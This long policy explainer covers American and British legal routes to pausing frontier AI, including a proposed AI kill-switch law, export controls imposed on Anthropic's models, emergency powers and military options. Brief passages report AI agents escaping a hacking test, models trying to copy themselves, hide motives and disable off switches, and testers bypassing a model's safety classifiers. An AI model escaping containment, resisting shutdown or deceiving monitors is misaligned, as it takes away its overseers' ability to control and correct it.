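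The secretary of homeland security could order a company to act after a "covered incident". Such incidents include:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

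The company would have to obey as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and confirm that it had carried out the order. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

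Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, or about $1.8 billion a quarter. That is less than a fifth of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A rich company might decide to pay, although the attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction.

This power could stop systems that are already running, but it would do little to halt development. The secretary could act only after an incident. The bill defines a covered company by the technology it sells to others, so a model still in training, which has no customers or revenue, may fall outside the law. Every action the bill lists concerns running a model or giving people access to it, though a secretary might argue that the power to order "proportionate" action includes pausing a training run.

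The bill also excludes incidents during "structured testing". OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the law did not apply. The government could reply that the test stopped being structured when more than a thousand agents escaped from it. The draft dates from July 13, before OpenAI disclosed the attack, and a revised version could settle the point. A more basic difficulty, according to Semafor, is that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable their off switches.

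After the midterms, Casar suggested a third approach, a "skinny bill" to ban recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might support. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to his larger bill, but Reason notes that that bill uses the term once and never defines it.

A definition would have to distinguish AI that builds its successor from ordinary programming with AI. Anthropic's models already write most of its code, so a ban on any AI help would immediately shut down its research programme. A ban that applied only when no human was involved would be easy to evade, since a company could pay someone to approve each change. Congress could instead require companies to wait before using a new model to improve the next one, as Anthropic already does for 14 days, or limit the computing power that AI agents may use for research without supervision. Inspectors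 would need access to company records to enforce either rule.

### Counting the votes

Any of these bills still unfinished when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will die, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

Each bill then goes to a committee, whose chair can ignore it. In the House, 218 members can force a vote by signing a discharge petition. They did so in November 2025 for a bill to release the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. President Trump dropped his opposition when he saw that he would lose, and the House passed the bill by 427 votes to 1. Opposition can collapse quickly, but this bill only released documents and didn't threaten an industry.

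The Senate is harder because most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010. Democrats needed 51 seats to take control in 2026 because the Republican vice president breaks ties. The table shows how many Republican votes a bill would need for different sizes of Democratic majority if every Democrat and every independent who sits with them voted for it.

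| Democratic senators, with allied independents | Republicans needed to end debate (60 votes) | Republicans needed to override a veto (67 votes) |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 9 | 16 |
| 53 | 7 | 14 |
| 55 | 5 | 12 |

Even these figures overstate a ban's chances, since many Democrats want safety rules but not a halt. When Sanders announced his plan, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the plan would get.

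If both chambers pass a bill, the president can veto it. At the United Nations in September, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he told the public that whoever wins superintelligence wins. The Constitution bars him from running again, so voters can pressure him only through Republicans who still face elections.

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, so if everyone votes, 34 senators or 146 representatives can sustain one. Congress overrode only one of Trump's ten vetoes in his first term, the one on the annual defence bill, which members of both parties are reluctant to lose. Attaching an AI rule to that bill is probably the best way to get one past an unwilling president, though Republican negotiators could insist on removing it before the bill passes.

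The Senate can get around the 60-vote rule in two ways. A simple majority of senators could abolish the rule, as one did for most nominations in 2013 and for Supreme Court nominations in 2017. The Senate can also pass certain budget bills by simple majority, but only if each provision has more than an incidental effect on taxes or spending. A heavy tax on large training runs might qualify, but a criminal ban almost certainly would not. The president could still veto a bill passed either way, so a federal ban before January 2029 needs either Trump's agreement or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

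A small change of opinion among Republicans could still matter for modest bills. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, attended a September conference on AI alongside Sanders, and the Kill Switch Act already has a Republican sponsor. With 53 Democrats in favour, the Act would need seven Republican senators and a president willing to sign a bill that gives his homeland security secretary more power.

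### Would a ban survive in court?

Congress has broad, settled power to regulate the national economy. In 2005 the Supreme Court allowed it to ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because home growing could affect the national market. Training a model for sale to customers across the country is much closer to ordinary commerce, so the companies would probably concede that Congress can regulate AI and argue that the particular law violates their rights.

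**Free speech.** Appeals courts have held that the First Amendment protects computer code because programmers use it to express ideas, but they have also let the government restrict what code does. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the law targeted the program's function rather than any idea in it. Courts usually uphold a law that targets code's function if it serves an important purpose and restricts no more speech than necessary.

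The Supreme Court has not decided whether training a model is speech. A limit on the amount of computation seems likely to survive, because it applies whatever the model is about. A ban on publishing research into better training methods would be much more likely to be struck down, since a scientific paper is plainly speech. The plan by Scher and colleagues limits both training and research, so American courts might uphold its limits on training but not those on research.

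**Property.** The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The Supreme Court applied this rule to a farmer's raisins in 2015. But the government may sometimes destroy dangerous property without paying its value. In 1928 the Court let Virginia cut down cedar trees that carried a disease fatal to nearby apple orchards, and the owners got nothing for the loss of the living trees.

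A company ordered to delete a model would cite the raisin case, in which the government had to pay for the property it took. The government would cite the cedar case, in which the state could have trees destroyed without paying for their value. It is unclear who would win, especially if the model had harmed no one. Companies would have a weaker claim over chips they could still use for other work. Courts normally respond to a taking by awarding money, not by blocking the law, so this challenge would make a halt more expensive without preventing it. Germany similarly paid its power companies when it closed their reactors.

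**Delegation.** Congress may let an agency fill in a law's details if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down laws for breaking this rule only in 1935, and it rejected a challenge in 2025. An instruction to license advanced AI safely would probably meet this test, although several justices want a stricter one. The court is less tolerant when an agency claims a vast new power under an old or unclear law. A halt that Congress wrote into law itself would therefore be much safer from legal challenge than one that an agency based on a statute about something else.

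Vagueness may be the biggest weakness of the Sanders and Casar bill. A criminal law must define clearly what it forbids. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with "a serious potential risk" of injury, because it was too unclear which crimes qualified. A ban on traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, with 20 years in prison for recklessness, is open to the same challenge. A limit of 10²⁵ operations is clearer, and courts could strike down the vague clause while keeping the pause.

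Judges could also suspend a ban while a lawsuit against it continued. In 2025 the Supreme Court told lower courts that they should generally protect only the people who sue, not everyone affected by a federal policy. That limit does little to protect an AI ban, because so few companies work at the frontier that all of them could join the lawsuit.

### What states can do, and whether Congress will stop them

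States have passed the first American laws on frontier AI, but none of them halts development. California's legislature came closer in 2024 when it passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The following year he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect employees who warn of dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. California can fine developers up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine them up to $3 million for repeat violations.

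A state might go further and ban the sale of AI models that developers trained in a dangerous way. States have general authority to protect their residents, and in 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of the pigs. The same reasoning might apply to AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic would find a sales ban hard to avoid, because they could not easily give up customers in California. A ban on training inside the state would be simpler to defend in court but much easier to avoid, because the companies' data centres are mostly elsewhere.

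Congress can override state AI laws, since valid federal law prevails over state law. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Supporters tried again in September 2025 with a separate bill for a temporary moratorium. Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025) lists the bill's last action as a referral to a dozen House committees that December.

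Newer proposals would override state AI rules and add federal ones. According to her office's section-by-section summary, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn's bill would require developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users. The bill's full title refers to ending "Regulatory Interstate Chaos". A House discussion draft from June 2026 would set up oversight of frontier AI, with independent organisations verifying developers' safety work, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Tech Jack Solutions, a weaker source, reports that this draft would freeze state AI rules for three years, but the site had not confirmed the duration.

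In September 2026 Fortune reported that Congress was still struggling to agree on AI rules much milder than a ban. The Senate's 60-vote rule makes a federal halt difficult, but it also protects state laws from being overridden by Congress. If a federal compromise set minimum standards and let states go further, supporters of a halt could still try to persuade the fifty state legislatures, but they would be left with only Congress if it replaced state laws with weak national rules.

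### Britain has fewer obstacles

A British government with a majority in the House of Commons could ban superintelligence much faster. It controls most of the parliamentary timetable and needs no supermajority, so a ban would depend mainly on the government's own support. The House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year but cannot block them for good. Courts can declare that an act of Parliament violates human rights, but they cannot strike it down.

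The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain, monitor and restrict its precursors, and begin work towards an international agreement, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. ControlAI wrote the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in September 2026 as a private member's bill, and it doesn't have the government's support.

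Sobel's membership of the governing party gives his bill no special priority. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* attributes the failure of most private members' bills to a lack of parliamentary time. The Commons normally sets aside only 13 Fridays a session for these bills, and opponents can use up the time by talking. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) says members often introduce such bills to draw attention to an issue.

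Private members' bills have nevertheless made major changes to the law, suspending the death penalty for murder in 1965 and legalising most abortions in 1967. Ministers preferred not to sponsor those bills but gave them enough time to pass, and Sobel's bill would need the same help. Sobel has joined more than 125 members of the two houses who support binding rules on the most powerful AI, but they make up only about a tenth of Parliament.

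He has also tried the quicker method of amending a government bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes his proposal to change the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that, as a last resort, a minister could order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs from several parties supported it. A government bill already has time in the Commons, so the amendment could become law within months if ministers accepted it. If they refused, their majority could vote it down.

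## What can a president and the security agencies stop without a new law?

Sobel's amendment would let a British minister shut down data centres in an emergency. The American government had no such law in June 2026, but it used an export control to force Anthropic to take two of the world's most capable AI models offline in one evening. An export control is a government restriction on passing goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals.

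### The June directive

In April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. On June 9 it released the next version in two forms. Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and infrastructure. Fable 5, which anyone could use, was the same model with classifiers added. As Perez explains, these programs checked each request and sent questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

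Amazon and five other companies testing Fable 5 found a way to bypass its classifiers and use the model's full hacking abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A US company took the problem to senior officials. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that, according to one official who spoke to Axios, the administration then tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

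On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a license. The ban included foreigners on Anthropic's staff in the United States. According to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Violating export-control law can bring up to 20 years in prison.

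Lutnick had not told Anthropic to cut off Americans. But the company switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time (The Next Web, 2026).

Anthropic objected that the workaround was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

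On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also asked Lutnick for an explanation, sending him twelve questions. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) includes questions about the evidence, whether other companies' models had the same abilities, and who would decide when access could resume. Ted Lieu, one of the four, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later.

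Lutnick partly lifted the ban on June 26, after two weeks of daily talks. He let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a license and wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the workaround and made Fable 5 available worldwide again on July 1.

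The government could remove the models this quickly because they ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. If a company has published a model's weights, anyone with a copy can keep running it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that once the weights are public, export controls can work only at certain chokepoints.

A similar order might also achieve less next time. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. Every AI company now has a reason to check its users' nationality, and a company that does so could obey such an order while still serving its American customers.

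The June directive did not halt development. It covered two finished models, and Anthropic's American staff could keep training new ones throughout the 19 days.

### OpenAI waits without an order

On June 26, the day Lutnick relaxed the ban on Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone but limited access at the White House's request, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. Altman called this "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not want such government vetting to become the norm. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

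Nobody had ordered OpenAI to wait. Perez traces the government's influence to voluntary testing agreements from August 2024. OpenAI had also just seen what happened to Anthropic after it did not agree to a pause. A request is quicker than an order and leaves no legal claim for a court to examine, but it works only on a company that wants the government's goodwill. OpenAI gave up less than two weeks of sales by waiting. Stopping training would cost it far more, so it would have much more reason to refuse.

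### Executive Order 14,409

President Trump signed an order on frontier AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), ten days before Lutnick's letter. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models are "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of how well they can hack. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

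All of this is voluntary. In section 3(c), Trump ruled out using that part of the order to impose a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" on the development or release of new models, so no official can use the order to stop a training run.

Industry had already weakened the order. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days of access, according to Lawfare, an online journal on national security law. The White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Twelve days later, Trump signed a version that allowed 30 days. Some critics had feared that voluntary review would turn into mandatory licensing.

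### The White House Accord

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It had no deadlines until the companies met in early December with the administration's AI task force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

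According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

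The companies have set no deadline for the audits, and none of these commitments requires anyone to stop training if an auditor finds something alarming. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own much of the computing power that AI developers rent, have not signed. The accord could still help with a later halt, since auditors who already know a company's systems could tell officials what it is training. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments legally binding.

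### Is this a licensing system?

Adam Conner works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the government's approach a de facto licensing system, an argument he develops further in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing. But officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it, under a framework the administration has not published. Conner argues that the threat of another export ban makes the system "voluntary" in name only.

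Conner worries most about abuse. A president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps because his family had invested in the competitor. He could also give his own party early access to a powerful model before an election. Conner does not object to the power itself, and he wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review.

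*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress on policy, instead describes Trump's order as an expansion of voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing. Developers can decline to take part, which the researchers consider a weakness. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

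A company that refused might also win in court. J. Benton Heath argues in the law journal Just Security that judges would immediately block a compulsory permit system unless it had a plausible basis in a statute, and Trump did not cite one in his order.

The June ban did not legally contradict that order, though Conner calls it a stark contradiction. Trump disclaimed only a licensing power based on one section of the order, and in another section he preserved every power that departments already had by law. Lutnick used one of those powers. Companies therefore have no general duty to ask permission before a release, but the government can hurt a company that ignores its wishes. To a company about to launch a product, this may feel much the same as licensing.

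The dispute is about releasing models. Under this system, officials examine a model after its developer has trained it, and the developer can use it internally to help build the next one even if the public never gets access. A long ban on releases would eventually reduce the money available for training, since a laboratory that spends billions of dollars a quarter on computing needs new products to sell. But that would take much longer than 19 days, and investors might cover the losses if they expected the ban to end.

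### Export controls

Lutnick cited two legal grounds in his letter, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department inform a company that it needs a license for a particular export, if there is an unacceptable risk that the export will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. The government never published its legal reasoning, so lawyers have had to work from these citations.

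The department often sends private letters of this kind to companies that want to sell chips or chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the Anthropic letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreigner in the world.

The department stretched the law in two other ways. It treated a whole AI model as controlled technology, when earlier rules had covered only weights or source code, and it treated using a model over the internet as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the department had said that letting a foreigner use software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary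 if the department already had that power.

Courts have not settled any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the directive went beyond what the law allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Anthropic restored access eight days later, and courts usually drop a case once the order it challenges is gone. The 2018 act also exempts the department's decisions from the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. But a future challenger could rely on the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling that judges need not accept an agency's reading of an unclear law.

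Even if judges accepted everything Lutnick did, export controls could not stop American engineers from training a model in Ohio for their own company, because nothing would pass to a foreigner. The government could bar foreign employees from the work, because showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States legally counts as an export. AI laboratories hire many researchers from abroad, so this could slow a laboratory for months. But the rules normally exempt permanent residents, and the company could reassign the work to them and to American citizens. Export controls would not allow the government to order those employees to stop.

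### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives the president much broader powers over business. After declaring a national emergency, he can block or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Presidents mostly use the act to impose sanctions. The emergency must involve an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States.

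An American company losing control of its own model would be a domestic threat, so to use the act, a president would have to stress a foreign one, such as Chinese spies stealing the model's weights. Judges seldom question a president's declaration of an emergency, so they might accept this. The president would also need to find a foreign interest in the property, such as a laboratory's foreign investors (the Japanese company SoftBank at OpenAI, for example) or its contracts with foreign suppliers. Blocking those deals could deprive a laboratory of money or equipment, but one with American funding and chips already in its data centres could keep training.

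The Supreme Court read the act narrowly in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, ruling six to three on February 20, 2026, that it did not authorise Trump's tariffs. The question was whether a power to "regulate" imports includes a power to tax them. A halt would be a prohibition, which the act does mention, so the decision weakens the legal case for a halt less than it may seem to.

The major questions doctrine is the Court's distrust of officials who claim vast new powers under old laws. Amar and Mazzone (2026), in *The Future of the “Major Questions Doctrine” and Executive Power*, think the most lasting part of the tariffs case may be the argument among nearly all the justices about whether this doctrine is legitimate and how far it extends. The three dissenters did not apply it to the tariffs because the law concerned national security. Vladeck, in *212. The Gorsuch-Kagan Tariffs Exchange*,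 finds this inconsistent because all three had applied it to President Biden's cancellation of student debt, which rested on a law that Vladeck also considers a national security law.

A president who used a 1977 law written for sanctions to stop a trillion-dollar industry would almost certainly face this objection. The dissenters' approach would help the president. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, considers the doctrine's future far from settled.

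The act also does not let a president restrict trade in information. Two federal judges relied on this exception in 2020 when they blocked Trump's orders against the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. An AI company could argue that its model's answers are information too. That argument would help a company that sells access to a chatbot much more than one defending a training run that has not yet produced any answers for customers.

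### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could direct industry towards military needs. It lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of others. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities as needed for national defence, and lets the government demand information from industry. Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them every few years.

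In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to order companies to tell the government when they were training models with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. He did not limit the training itself. Trump cancelled the order on January 20, 2025, before any court had ruled on whether the act allowed it.

The power to allocate could reach further. A president might order cloud companies to reserve their AI chips for defence work, leaving none for frontier training. But under the act, before controlling the distribution of a material on the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting normal distribution. AI chips are scarce, but it would be hard to argue that the armed forces need all of them, especially if the chips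 then sat unused.

The United States has closed an industry in a similar way before. In October 1942 the government ordered non-essential gold mines to shut so that their workers and equipment could go to mines producing metals for the war. It acted under a wartime law with an allocation power much like that in the 1950 act. In 1958 the Supreme Court held that the government did not owe the mine owners compensation. But the government closed the mines to help fight a world war, not because it thought gold was dangerous. A president who wanted to stop AI training because the training itself seemed dangerous would be using the power for nearly the opposite of its purpose.

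A president cannot avoid these limits by relying on the powers of the office alone. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to keep a strike from interrupting supplies for the Korean War. Although the country was at war, the Supreme Court ordered him to return them because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* surveyed federal powers over AI hardware and the creation and spread of models, and concluded that comprehensive oversight would probably require substantial new legislation. The government can combine its existing powers, for example by demanding training reports under one law and blocking foreign investment under another, which might seriously obstruct one company. But none of these laws gives a president clear authority to order every American laboratory to stop.

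### What intelligence agencies can find out

Intelligence agencies have little power to give orders themselves and instead gather information for people who can. The 1947 law that created the Central Intelligence Agency denies it police powers and any role in internal security. Under Trump's order, the NSA can decide that a model is a covered frontier model, but that decision does not oblige the developer to do anything.

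The agencies also have much less freedom to spy on American companies than on foreign ones. They can intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. To target an American inside the country for foreign intelligence, they generally need an order from a special court, which must find probable cause that the target is working for a foreign power. An American executive training a dangerous model for an American company does not meet that test.

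Foreign surveillance collects some Americans' messages, such as when a researcher in San Francisco writes to a colleague in London. But in a decision published in January 2025, a federal judge in New York ruled that the Federal Bureau of Investigation had violated the Constitution by searching such material for an American's messages without a warrant. If other courts agree, officials will find it harder to use foreign surveillance to monitor a domestic laboratory.

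So the government depends largely on what companies choose to share. The warning about Fable 5 came from a company. Trump's order may bring in more information, because developers can ask whether a model still under development is covered. But a company that wanted to hide a training run would not ask. The classified tests measure a model's ability to hack, so they could miss other reasons to stop it. A model that is mediocre at hacking could still deceive the people supervising it.

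The security agencies are also customers of AI companies. Three days after the order on frontier models, Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. An agency that relies on frontier AI could still warn the president that the technology had become too dangerous, but it would risk losing access to it.

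### The next decision can reverse it

An executive order lasts only as long as presidents want it to. Biden's order on AI lasted less than 15 months, until Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office. In January 2025, Biden's officials also published the AI diffusion rule, which would have put export controls on the weights of advanced models. By May, Trump's Commerce Department had announced that it would rescind the rule.

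The same president can also change course. Trump took office promising to keep the government out of the AI industry's way, but by June 2026 his administration was deciding which companies could use Mythos 5. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls this a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Anthropic got its models back after 19 days of negotiation, when Lutnick decided that its safeguards were good enough. He had not published a standard, so outsiders could not judge whether the models had become safe or the company had become more cooperative.

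An order that companies expect to end soon also has less effect while it lasts. A laboratory that expected a halt to last a decade would dismiss researchers and sell its chips, but one that expected it to last only until the next election would keep both, continue whatever research the order allowed, and lobby the likely winner. A temporary order could still give Congress time to pass a law, but the president would have to support the law, or at least not veto it. Without a law, the next president could revoke the order after taking office on January 20, 2029, even if it had survived every court challenge.

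## What could the military do?

A president who orders an AI laboratory to close could, in some circumstances, send soldiers to enforce the order. In April 1944, President Roosevelt ordered the government to take over the Chicago offices of the retailer Montgomery Ward, which had defied a wartime labour ruling. When the company's chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to leave, two soldiers carried him out on the attorney general's instructions.

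The armed forces also buy AI from the companies whose AI development a halt would stop, and they are the last resort for enforcing an international ban.

### Soldiers at home

In a democracy, civilians who answer to voters decide what the armed forces do. The American president is commander in chief, a civilian secretary runs the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), and Congress sets the military's rules and budget. Officers advise these civilians and carry out their decisions.

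However, soldiers must refuse plainly criminal orders, and can go to prison for obeying them. In 1973 a military appeals court rejected Lieutenant William Calley's defence that he was following orders when he killed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. But soldiers must presume that an order is lawful unless it obviously isn't, so an officer told to guard a working data centre can't refuse just because he thinks AI will kill everyone. The duty to refuse also gives soldiers no power to act on their own, so they couldn't use it to shut down a laboratory.

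The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law inside the United States unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. The act does not cover National Guard troops under a governor's command. In September 2025 a federal judge found that the Trump administration had broken the act by using troops for police work in Los Angeles, though an appeals court soon put his order on hold. The military can still lend civilian officers equipment and expertise. Army engineers could probably advise inspectors on how to disconnect a large data centre safely, but they could not search it or arrest anyone.

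The main exception is the Insurrection Act, a set of laws that Congress passed between 1792 and 1871. It lets the president send troops when a state asks for help against an insurrection, or when he considers that unlawful obstruction has made it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. President Eisenhower used it in 1957 after the governor of Arkansas defied a federal court by using the state's National Guard to keep Black pupils out of a school in Little Rock. A company that barred its gates against federal marshals might also count as an obstruction, but one that challenged its closure in court would not. Marshals could deal with almost any company's security guards, so soldiers would add little unless a governor took the company's side.

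Germany's constitution is stricter. The armed forces may act at home only where it expressly permits, mainly after disasters and in extreme emergencies. They may help the police fight organised, armed insurgents who threaten the state or its democratic order, but only if the police cannot cope, and the armed forces must stop if either chamber of parliament demands it. The police would deal with a company that refused to switch off its chips.

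If a general closed the American AI laboratories without orders, he would show that the army can shut down an industry without asking anyone. Even if most of the public approved, voters would have no way to reopen the laboratories or to stop him from closing something else. In 2013 many Egyptians welcomed the army's removal of an unpopular elected president. The general who led the coup became president the next year and still held the office a decade later. The closure of the laboratories also might not last, because soldiers would have a duty to disobey the general, and any civilian government that regained control could let the companies resume.

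### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The military can put pressure on an AI company as a customer, even without an emergency. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to drop its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses".

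Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, the company argued that AI enables kinds that existing law was not written to address. A Trump administration official said there was a large grey area around both categories and that the Pentagon could not negotiate over individual uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

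On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without its restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the district court's order, pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

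Amodei refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors from doing any business with the company. Within hours OpenAI signed a contract that allowed "all lawful purposes" but kept OpenAI's own safety guardrails, according to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk*.

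Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | District court in San Francisco, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person might manipulate a product so that it fails, whatever the motive |
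| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's opinions? | Yes | No, Anthropic had refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Lin struck down the designation | The judges upheld the designation 2–1 |

Lin found that once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what the military asks it. She noted that the day after Hegseth formally found the company to be a risk, a senior Pentagon official told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Her ruling also blocked the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors.

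The appeals court's majority was more worried about later versions of Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that Anthropic shapes each version's behavior through training and that the Pentagon has to keep updating its models. The Pentagon also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority still took seriously the possibility that an overly restricted model might shut down during a mission.

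Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's terms and being officially labeled a security threat. Thayer (2026) takes the opposite view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

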